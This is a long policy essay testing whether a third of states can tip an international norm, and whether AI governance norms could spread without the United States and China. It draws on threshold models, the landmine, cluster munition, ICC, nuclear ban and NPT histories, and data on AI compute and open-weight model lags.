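Many governments would object to any rule that Washington and Beijing wrote for everyone. According to CNAS, some developing countries already fear that strict safety rules would keep them from making full use of AI, and China has encouraged that fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, has caused similar resentment. An essay on legitimacy and power by Ikenberry and Kupchan also supports the objection. They write that domination is legitimate when a state's leadership rests on "right as well as might", whereas an arrangement between two rivals to protect their lead would rest only on might.

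Defenders of a bilateral start can reply that a rule limiting the two powers' own developers takes nothing from Kenya or Brazil, whereas a rule against new entrants would restrict them. A bilateral start can also lead to wider participation. Sun suggests using the United Nations to develop basic principles and, in time, binding rules with more legitimacy. Xiao Qian, the other Chinese participant in the exchange with Sisson, wants the two countries to help developing states build their own AI capacity. Waiting for every country to agree could also take a long time. Yang reports in *Machine warfare is coming* that Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, has warned that a major global convention on military AI is unlikely in the short term.

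The reply works better for the claim that agreement between the United States and China is necessary than for the claim that it is sufficient. If only American and Chinese developers can build a dangerous system, the two governments can restrain them whether or not other countries think the rule is fair. But a cascade depends on those other countries, and so does preventing dangerous systems once developers elsewhere can build them.

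## Is a third of states a real threshold?

A coalition without the United States and China can start a cascade only if other governments begin to follow once it reaches a certain size. Finnemore and Sikkink put that size at about a third of states. They base this on a simple count of supporters for landmines and a statistical study for women's suffrage, which is the better evidence.

### Where the third comes from

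Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, analyzed when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. They compared the influence of each country's domestic political and organizational conditions with that of its international links. Over the century, domestic conditions became less important and international links became more important.

Finnemore and Sikkink treat 1930, when that change in causes occurred, as the tipping point. Twenty states, a third of the total, happened to have adopted the norm by then. This does not show that reaching twenty produced the change, or that fifteen adopters would have been too few.

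The count also depends on what qualifies as a state. Twenty is a third of sixty states but only 15% of the 133 countries in the study, many of which were colonies in 1930. The Pew Research Center, which includes self-administering territories, finds that at least 20 nations gave women the vote before the United States did in 1920, which would put the twentieth adoption by 1920 rather than 1930. *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* (2016), a study of how provisions spread among national constitutions, has the same problem of a "changing denominator" as countries write new constitutions.

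Adoption did speed up after 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink count from 1848, which gives about one adoption every four years up to 1930, compared with 48 in the next twenty years, a tenfold increase in the rate. Counting from 1890, when the study's data begin, the increase is still fivefold.

But a norm can speed up without having a threshold. Suppose every adopter has the same small chance of winning over each state that has not yet adopted. If *x* is the share of states that have adopted, the speed of adoption is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which peaks when half of states have adopted. At a third, the norm is spreading at 89% of its top speed and two and a half times as fast as at a tenth. Somebody looking at the curve could easily mark a tipping point there, although each adopter's chance of winning over another state has not changed. Any norm that most states end up adopting must also pass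 a third at some time.

### Thresholds without a fixed number

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how a real tipping point can arise. In its example, 100 people in a square might start a riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before that person does. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting.

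If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds differ by only one person, but a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as a mob of radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the process stops when *r* = *F*(*r*). Granovetter tried this on a crowd of 100, using bell-shaped distributions of thresholds that always averaged 25. When the thresholds were fairly similar, about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds vary, passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

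If states behave like this, the tipping point depends on how their thresholds are distributed, and there is no reason for it to be the same for every norm. Granovetter adds that a person's threshold is specific to the situation, so it may differ from one riot to the next. A government that owns no landmines may join a ban after ten others have, while one with a mined border may wait until its neighbor joins. Both could have quite different thresholds for a rule about AI. A one-third rule could hold for every norm only if thresholds were distributed similarly each time, and two cases can't show that.

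A threshold also describes what a person does, regardless of what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys who mostly disapproved of stealing but joined in because they would lose status if they refused. Governments could likewise adopt a norm during a cascade without believing in it, and might abandon it when the pressure stops.

### The experiment that found 25%

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different one.

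In five groups, confederates made up 21% or less of the players, and by the last round only about 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up at least 25%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had just one more confederate than the group that failed.

This is good evidence that tipping points exist, and 25% is not far from a third. But Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. In their model, the required share rises with the number of past rounds that players remember. Earlier theories and case studies had proposed anything from 10% to 40%.

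States have different incentives from the players, and this matters more than how many states there are. The players did not care what they called a face, and they always gained by matching the majority. A government that gives up a weapon or restrains a profitable AI company loses something even if every other government does the same. When Centola and colleagues added a bias toward the old name to their computer model, a slightly larger minority could still overturn that name. But the model's players still gained by matching one another, whereas a state may gain most by breaking a rule that its rivals obey.

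The confederates also never changed their minds, whereas governments sometimes do. The United States, for example, first supported a landmine ban and then refused to join the treaty. Another difference is that the players saw only their partner's choice each round, while a government can see everyone who has signed a treaty. States could therefore respond more to a running total than the players did, so the experiment may overstate the share needed as easily as understate it.

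The most important difference for AI is that every player had the same power. Centola and colleagues also put the players in a fully connected network, where anyone could meet anyone else. In international politics, some states have far more influence than others, and most governments pay more attention to some countries than to others.

### What governments react to

In a hypothetical world of ten states, two large states each have 30% of the world's influence and eight small ones each have 5%. One small state is willing to adopt a norm by itself. Of the other seven, one waits until earlier adopters reach 10%, the next until they reach 20%, and so on up to 70%. The large states will not adopt it first unless someone makes a deal with them.

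Suppose governments count every adopter equally, regardless of size, so that each adds 10%. The first small state brings the total to 10%, which is enough for the second to join. That brings the total to 20%, which is enough for the third, and so on until all eight small states have joined without either large one.

If governments weigh influence instead, the first small state to join adds only 5% of the total. The next state won't join until the adopters' share reaches 10%, so the norm stops spreading. Campaigners could persuade that state to join anyway, but this would raise the share only to 10%, and the following state is waiting for 20%, so they would have to win over every state separately.

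A deal that brought in both large states would change this immediately. Their combined influence of 60% would be enough to bring in seven of the small states, which would raise the total to 95% and bring in the eighth.

One large state would be nearly as effective. Its 30% is enough for four small states to join, which raises the total to 50%. Two more then join, making 60%, and one more makes 65%. The last small state would join only at 70%, so it stays out.

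| What governments react to | Who moves first | Small states that join |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters | One small state | 8 of 8 |
| Influence of adopters | One small state | 1 of 8 |
| Influence of adopters | Both large states | 8 of 8 |
| Influence of adopters | One large state | 7 of 8 |

The result in this example depends on the thresholds chosen. If each were half as high, a small state's 5% would always be enough to bring in the next, and all eight would join even when governments weigh influence. A coalition of middle powers can therefore succeed only if other governments count how many states have joined or are easy to persuade. The case for starting with Washington and Beijing depends on other governments weighing influence and being fairly reluctant to join. Much of the dispute over whether AI norms can spread without the two powers is about how other governments decide whether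 to join.

Governments may also react mainly to countries they feel close to. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a 50% threshold in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. If that person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%. The person therefore joins, although someone with the same threshold and no friends in the crowd would not.

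Some evidence suggests that states follow the countries they have ties to. *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress* finds strong coordination between countries that share a colonial history and a legal system. Elkink and Grund (2019), in *Modelling Diffusion through Statistical Network Analysis*, propose a model in which each country responds to the particular countries it is connected to, and they apply it to the spread of same-sex marriage. If AI norms spread through such ties, the worldwide total of adopting states is the wrong measure, because a rule could become normal in Latin America or Europe and spread no further.

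### Problems with the rule

Finnemore and Sikkink called their hypotheses tentative and wrote only that tipping "rarely" comes before a third of states adopt a norm, which few outcomes could contradict. The number still merits close examination because other scholars have used it. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, uses it as a "rule of thumb" for deciding when states' agreement on how to interpret a legal rule is widespread enough. The test is a third of states, including the critical ones. If that means all of the critical ones, it is stricter than the 1998 version, which required only some of them. On security matters, Stimmer usually treats the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as critical, so the United States and China would each have to agree or at least not object.

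Another problem is that both original examples are norms that succeeded. Successes are the right cases for testing whether tipping rarely comes before a third of states, because a norm that took off much earlier would count against the rule. But two cases are too few. Campaigners also want to know whether reaching a third makes a cascade likely, and answering that requires counting the norms that won over a third of states and then stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink name temperance as a campaign that never tipped, but they do not report how many states it had won over.

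Treaties' own requirements for entry into force do not support a threshold of a third either. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications, the cluster munitions treaty 30 and the nuclear ban treaty 50, or between about 15% and 26% of UN members. If these numbers reflect experienced negotiators' sense of how much support a rule needs, the negotiators disagree about the amount. Those who drafted the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests evidently cared more about which states joined than about how many, since it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. It is still not in force.

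Even an accurate count can hide disagreement, because states may adopt the same words and mean different things by them. Stimmer separates a norm's "frame", the principle that justifies an action, from its "claim", the action that should follow from it. For example, President George W. Bush and his critics both invoked the ban on torture. Bush repeatedly said that the United States did not torture, while his critics objected to the interrogation methods his administration allowed. Similarly, a hundred governments could endorse human control over weapons but disagree about whether a particular drone meets that requirement.

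Stimmer argues that agreement on a principle still makes some actions much harder to justify, and the Bush administration's interpretations did not last once criticism grew. But a researcher looking for a threshold would have to decide whether to count the states that accept the principle or those that accept what it requires, which may be far fewer.

### Imitation or a common cause

Governments can also adopt a norm at about the same time without influencing one another. Granovetter quotes an example from the sociologist Max Weber: when a shower begins, people in the street all put up their umbrellas at once because they are getting wet.

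The spread of women's suffrage after 1930 was partly like this. Those twenty years included the Second World War and the start of decolonization, and Japan gave women the vote under American occupation. Teele, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, offers another explanation for the largest group of countries, which introduced women's suffrage gradually. Politicians facing competition extended the vote when they expected women to support their party, and suffrage organizations helped by showing them how women might vote.

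Domestic politics continued to matter around the supposed tipping point. *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America* compares Uruguay and Ecuador, which adopted women's suffrage early, with Peru, which did not, although it elected a constitutional congress in 1931. In most of the region, according to the paper, conflicts over class and religion gave politicians reasons both for and against reform, and they blocked it. Reform came early only where those conflicts were weak or the issue had not become partisan.

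This does not rule out imitation. An occupying power or a newly independent government may write women's suffrage into a constitution because doing so has come to seem normal. Countries copying each other would explain the growing importance of international links in the study by Ramirez and colleagues, but so would a world war that affected many countries at once.

The landmine case has a simpler common cause, the treaty's opening date. Nobody could sign before 3 December 1997, so the 121 signatures in two days reflect the organizers' choice of date. Petrova describes the landmine and cluster munition cascades as "engineered" by campaign groups and leading states. Other governments still had to decide to attend, and their decisions may have influenced one another in the months before the conference, but the signature dates cannot show whether they did.

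Ratifications are more useful, since governments ratify one at a time over several years. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. The benefit of joining rises over time, which could produce a wave of ratifications even if no government cared what the others did. Each new member can also make joining more or less attractive to governments still outside. Wagner uses ratification dates to estimate the direction and size of this effect for several treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

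The direction matters because the one-third rule assumes that adopters attract more adopters. Under the Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, which encouraged outsiders to join. But outsiders also had a reason to wait, since they would benefit from a repaired ozone layer without paying for it. A norm of restraint in AI could have the same problem, because if most countries with AI developers held back, the rest might see a better chance of winning. Even where ratifications encourage more ratifications, the reason may be trade, and a method like Wagner's would not by itself show that any government felt obliged to follow.

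### What would test the rule for AI

The usual statistical tool for this question is event history analysis, which *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* (2025) calls "the whether and when test". A researcher would record whether each state had adopted the norm in each month. The analysis then estimates which factors raise or lower the chance that a state that has not adopted the norm will do so next.

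The norm would have to be specific enough for people to agree on which states had adopted it. A law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release would be specific enough, but support for "responsible AI" would not. Researchers should count endorsements separately from adoptions, and choose which norms to study before they know which ones succeed.

They would then need to track, over time, the share of states that had adopted each norm, the same share weighted by influence, and the share among each state's allies, neighbors and trading partners. The data should also include domestic campaigns and events that affect all states, such as a serious AI accident or a summit.

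The one-third rule would gain support if, for several AI norms, the chance of adoption rose sharply at around a third of states, stayed high after allowing for events that affected many states at once, and no longer depended on domestic campaigns. It would lose support if the sharp rise regularly came at a tenth. If many norms passed a third and then stalled for years, that would not contradict the rule as written, because Finnemore and Sikkink never said a cascade was certain at that point, but the rule would be of little use to campaigners. If the chance of adoption rose steadily instead, that would suggest ordinary diffusion without a threshold.

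Another approach, described by Granovetter, is to infer thresholds from the order in which people adopt something. David Dozier tried this with data on family planning in 23 Korean villages, using 18 villages to work out which women adopted early and then predicting the outcome in the other five. His predictions beat standard methods once the equations explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, although he used some information that would not have been available in advance. Researchers could use earlier treaties to predict which states will adopt AI norms first. These predictions might be poor, because a government that gladly gave up landmines may have an AI industry to protect.

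The influence of the two AI powers, the United States and China, would be the hardest to measure. For each norm, a dataset could contain more than a hundred adoptions by smaller states but at most one by each power. If adoption accelerated after one of them joined, researchers would have to compare many norms to separate that state's influence from the effect of whatever had persuaded it to join.

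## What happened to norms that large powers refused

The landmine ban is the best-known norm to have spread against the wishes of the largest military powers, but there are others. The United States, China and Russia have also stayed out of the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, the International Criminal Court and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together during the Cold War.

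| Treaty | Opened | Time until a third of states had joined | Members now | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1968 | under 2 years | about 190 | India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Landmine ban | 1997 | just over a year | 162 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Criminal court | 1998 | just under 4 years | about 125 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Cluster munitions ban | 2008 | about 3 years | about 110 | United States, China, Russia, India |
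| Nuclear weapons ban | 2017 | just under 5 years | about 75 | all nine nuclear-armed states |

(A third means a third of the UN's members at the time. The NPT figure includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.)

All five treaties reached a third of states, but not all of them grew quickly afterwards. Membership of the landmine ban doubled in less than four years, to about 130 at the end of 2002. The criminal court passed a third in April 2002 and gained roughly 25 more members by the end of 2003, but the next 30 or so took two decades. The nuclear ban passed a third in June 2022 and has gained only about ten members since. Finnemore and Sikkink's article has no case like this, where a third of states adopted a norm and adoption then stalled.

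### Landmines in 1997

The order of events in 1997 makes it hard to say what set off the landmine cascade. Sixty states supported a ban by May. Britain's new Labour government endorsed it later that month, and France's new Socialist-led government followed in June. In the last week of June, 97 governments signed a declaration of support at a conference in Brussels.

The number of supporters rose by more than half in the same few weeks in which Britain and France, two important mine producers, changed sides. Other governments may have been reacting to the total, to the British and French decisions, or to the December deadline. Britain and France changed sides after the count had reached a third of states, which fits the idea that numbers attract critical states. But both had just elected new governments, and their decisions may owe more to those elections than to the sixty states already in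 support.

The case is also weak evidence about a coalition with no critical states. South Africa had already backed a ban by May, and Britain and France supported one months before anyone signed the treaty. An AI coalition without the United States and China would be more like a landmine campaign that had recruited hardly any mine producers.

### American policy and American conduct

The United States has changed its landmine policy with nearly every recent change of president. As Just Security reported in 2014, the Obama administration banned new production and said it was "diligently" looking for a way to join the treaty. Since then:

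- In January 2020 President Trump cancelled the Obama limits, which the White House said could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". The new policy allowed mines that destroy or deactivate themselves to be used anywhere.
- In June 2022 President Biden went back to barring the weapons everywhere except the Korean peninsula, as Kimball and Gordaneer (2022), in *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*, reported.
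- In late 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine, in two batches approved twelve days apart, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.
- In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits again and let senior commanders decide when to use mines.

American conduct has been much steadier than American policy. American forces last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in 1991, when they laid 117,634 in Iraq and Kuwait, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that wants the United States to join the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports one isolated use since then, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States also produced no new mines and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

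The norm can't account for all of this restraint, because the last large-scale use came six years before the treaty and Congress stopped exports in 1992. Mines may also have been easy for the United States to give up. In the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association criticized the 2025 decision and said the country faces no military threat for which mines are "on balance useful". If he is right, American restraint is weak evidence of what a norm can do when a country would have to give up a militarily useful weapon.

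The norm probably had some effect. The Obama policy was explicitly a step toward the treaty, and even the 2025 memo keeps part of the rule. In it, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) still promises not to use "persistent" mines. Each mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. FCNL doubts that such mines are safe, citing a government audit that found those used in the Gulf War failed 150 times as often as the military had reported.

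The United States has rejected the landmine ban but accepted a narrower rule that mines should not stay dangerous for years. That rule suits a country that can afford more sophisticated mines. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A superpower might refuse a demanding rule on testing but adopt a weaker version that its companies already meet.

### Why five European members left

No state had left the landmine treaty until 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December that year, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

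All five states cited Russia as their reason for leaving the Ottawa mine ban treaty. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states wrote that military threats had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed to the country's long border with Russia, "which is not a party to the Ottawa Agreement". The Finnish military had concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and suit a conscript army because they are simple to use, according to Radio Canada International's *Finland leaves Ottawa mine ban treaty, citing geopolitical security concerns*.

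Stubb's remark matters most for the question of critical states. Russia's refusal did not stop the norm from spreading in 1997, or stop Finland from joining in 2012. But members next to Russia faced an army that used the weapon, and once they thought that army might attack them, they saw the treaty as a handicap. A hold-out can be unimportant while a norm is spreading and later become critical to whether it lasts.

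Estonia's reasons were different. Its defense minister said in March 2025 that the military saw no need for the mines and had no plans to stockpile or use them, but that countries in the region should decide "in solidarity", as Euronews (2025) reported. Estonia, in other words, left partly because its neighbors were leaving, which is what a follower does in a cascade, only in reverse. (It may have changed its mind about the mines since. FCNL lists Estonia among the states that intend to acquire new stocks, and says that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.)

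The reverse cascade has not spread beyond the region so far. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts the current membership at 162, down from 166 before the exits.

The departing states also still talk as if the norm applies to them. The four ministers promised to keep protecting civilians in war, and the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs said that Finland "remains committed to the humanitarian objectives" of the treaty it was leaving. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Finland's need to justify its exit means that the norm against mines still exists there.

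Ukraine may do more damage to the treaty than the five that left. A member at war cannot withdraw, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced it would "suspend" the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected this at their meeting in December, but the same ABC News report, summarizing the campaign's annual monitoring, says that Ukraine has been using mines. The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of International Norms*, a paper written for American policymakers, cites scholars who argue that norms decay more from other states' failure to condemn violations than from the violations themselves. On that view, the members' reaction is worrying. They expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak.

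The practical results are still impressive. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), drawing on the same monitoring, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but that total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because many of the casualties were in Myanmar, which never joined, or among Syrians returning to already contaminated land.

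### Cluster munitions and the criminal court

The cluster munitions ban followed the landmine model closely and got a weaker result. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined, but many countries that expected to need the weapons did not, including Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia. Lithuania joined but left in March 2025, the first member to do so. Amnesty International (2025) linked that departure to the withdrawals from the landmine ban that followed.

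The United States again moved partway toward the rule and then back. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that within ten years it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. But the Pentagon dropped its deadline in 2017, and the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Russia has used them heavily there since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, noted in December 2026 that casualties had risen by almost 240% in the latest monitoring. Most members still follow the norm, but it has done very little to limit the weapons' use in a major war between two states that never accepted it.

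The criminal court provoked more active resistance because it can prosecute people whose governments have not joined, including Americans and Russians, for war crimes committed on a member's territory. A government can more easily ignore a landmine treaty it has not joined, because the treaty places no direct obligations on it.

Congress passed a law in 2002 authorizing the president to free Americans detained by the International Criminal Court, and the Bush administration pressed about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it. Yet in 2005 the same administration let the UN Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 the United States, Russia and China all voted to refer Libya. These powers were willing to use the court against others, but when it investigated Americans and Israelis, the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its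 officials, in 2020 and again in 2025.

Members of the International Criminal Court have not reliably enforced its warrants either. Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary received Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, although the court had issued warrants for both men. Hungary also gave notice that it would leave the court. Mongolia depends on Russia for fuel and seems to have had little to gain from arresting its neighbor's president. The court has prosecuted rebels, militia leaders and a few heads of weaker states, but it has never tried a senior official of a major power.

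Large powers will probably treat AI proposals that penalize outsiders, such as the middle-power plan for a ban on superintelligence, the way they treated the court rather than the way they treated the landmine ban.

### The nuclear ban

In 2017, 122 governments, or 63% of UN members, voted for the text of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its organizers copied the method used to ban landmines and went ahead without any of the nuclear-armed states. About 75 governments have since joined the treaty.

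The hold-outs have not moved toward the rule. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals, and outside experts estimate that China's grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to at least 600 in 2025. In 2020 the American government wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw. That suggests it disliked the stigma, but not that it considered giving up weapons because of it.

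Two features of the membership explain most of this. Nearly all members had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so joining the ban changed little in their behavior. And roughly thirty countries rely on American nuclear weapons for their defense, which makes them both the hardest for Washington to dismiss and the least able to join. Norway and the Netherlands, which led or hosted parts of the earlier weapons campaigns, have not joined this treaty. A ban on superintelligence among states without frontier developers would resemble this treaty much more than the landmine ban, because its members would give up something they did not have, while the American allies that might influence Washington would rely on American AI for their security.

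Supporters can answer that the treaty is young and that stigma was also slow to change American landmine policy. That is a fair answer for nuclear weapons, which states have lived with for eight decades, but less so for AI.

### The rule that two rivals wrote

The NPT shows that joint endorsement by two rivals can quickly win a treaty wide support. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in the following January. More than sixty states, about half of the UN's membership, signed on the opening day in July 1968.

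France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France had left its seat empty on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty, but promised to behave as if it had signed. China denounced the treaty as a superpower scheme and, by most accounts, helped Pakistan's weapons program in the early 1980s. Both joined in 1992, by which time well over a hundred other states had. The norm therefore reached its tipping point without two of the five recognized nuclear powers, though it had the support of the two most important, the United States and the Soviet Union.

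Superpower leadership gave the nuclear treaty speed, near-universal membership and enforcement, which the landmine campaign never had. International inspectors check that members do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs, and the Soviet Union kept control of the nuclear fuel it supplied to its allies. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty is not the only reason, since many governments did not want nuclear weapons or felt safe under an ally's protection, but the two superpowers also provided much of that protection.

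The weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was that it restrained other countries but not the powers that drafted it. The 1967 drafts contained no binding article on disarmament. Other governments insisted on one, and got a promise to negotiate "in good faith" with no deadline. The world's stock of warheads then rose from under 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and the later cuts, to around 12,000, came mainly from separate deals between Washington and Moscow. India refused to join, citing the treaty's unequal treatment of states with and without nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Decades of frustration over the disarmament promise also helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

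The NPT is good evidence that two rivals can lead others to accept a rule that preserves the rivals' advantage. It is much weaker evidence that the rivals would restrain themselves, or that a cascade would follow if they did. For AI, the closest parallel is an agreement to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and new entrants. A limit on what American and Chinese companies may build is further from what the superpowers agreed to in 1968.

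Agreeing on a treaty's wording does not guarantee compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history while a party to it. An AI agreement would be open to the same kind of cheating if neither side could check what the other was training.

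### How far AI resembles landmines

The landmine ban did well without the large powers largely because of features specific to landmines. The weapon was cheap and of limited value to most armies, so governments gave up little. Its victims were visible and sympathetic, and inspectors could count stockpiles. Most importantly, a country could benefit without Russia or the United States joining, because clearing its own fields protected its own farmers.

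Frontier AI differs on nearly every point. Its developers spend enormous sums because they expect enormous returns, and governments increasingly see it as a source of military power. Outsiders can easily see a large data center, but not what it is training. If the danger is a system that escapes human control, a country that restrains itself gets no local protection. The European withdrawals suggest that a technology's value matters most among these factors. Finland's mines were as cheap in 2025 as in 2012 and did the same harm to civilians, but the Finnish government had come to think it might need them.

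However, the high cost of frontier AI also makes one part of the problem easier, because only a few companies can train a frontier model. Almost anyone can make a landmine, and ABC News lists armed groups in a dozen countries that used them in the latest monitoring period. No treaty between governments could have bound those groups. An AI rule could be more effective than the landmine ban if the governments of those few companies accepted it, but much less effective if they rejected it.

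Some AI norms share the features that helped the landmine campaign. The clearest example is a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children. Its victims are identifiable, no government loses anything it values, and each country can prosecute offenders and block services on its own territory. Rules against using AI to impersonate real people, or requiring companies to label synthetic video, are similar, though governments that use such material for propaganda would have something to lose. Such norms could plausibly spread and do some good without American or Chinese support.

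Autonomous weapons fall in between. They have visible victims, and even partial compliance does some good. But investigators cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the strike, and the weapons are becoming more valuable in the same region where states have just withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A ban on autonomous weapons could win many signatures and later lose the states that feel most threatened.

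A rule requiring developers to test frontier models before release is also a mixed case. A country without a frontier developer can still give its customers some protection by keeping untested models off its market, but the rule would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only inside its own laboratories. Almost nothing from the landmine case applies to limits on training the most capable systems, for which the nuclear treaties are the better guide.

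## Which states are critical to which AI norm

A state is critical in the practical sense if a norm's goal fails without it. Which states are critical therefore depends on who can build, sell or use the systems the norm covers. A limit on training frontier models has a different set of critical states from a rule on armed drones or fake videos.

### What the United States and China hold

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, has the most detailed figures on computing power and uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up. An older Epoch AI count adds up the performance of known chip clusters. Stanford University's AI Index is the usual reference for models and investment, and The Next Web (2026) reported the main figures from this year's edition.

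| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by where the chips ended up | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known chip clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Notable new models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

The Chinese figures are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems. Smuggling also hides some chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The investment row leaves out Chinese state funds.

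By these counts, China has about a seventh of America's computing power and attracts a twenty-third as much private investment. But Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. In judging whether China is critical to a norm about dangerous models, the gap in performance matters more than the gap in chips, because the norm has to cover whatever a country's developers can build.

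The rest of the world has about 18% of the computing power in the customs count, more than China, but very little of it goes into frontier models. According to Poleg's chart, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China accounted for nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models as of August 2026.

### Models that anyone can download

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves and run it without the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days such models trail the leaders. It takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's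 Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a wider gap:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of capabilities.
- For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October.
- *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

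Even a model that is half a year behind the leading models can do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

A rule that binds only the developer's own state is weaker once the public can download the model's weights. A regulator can order a company to change or switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but nobody can recall copies from computers around the world. Users abroad can keep an old version, retrain it to remove its safeguards and pass it on. Also, if American law made American developers hold back a dangerous capability, Americans might still be able to download it from a Chinese developer a few months later.

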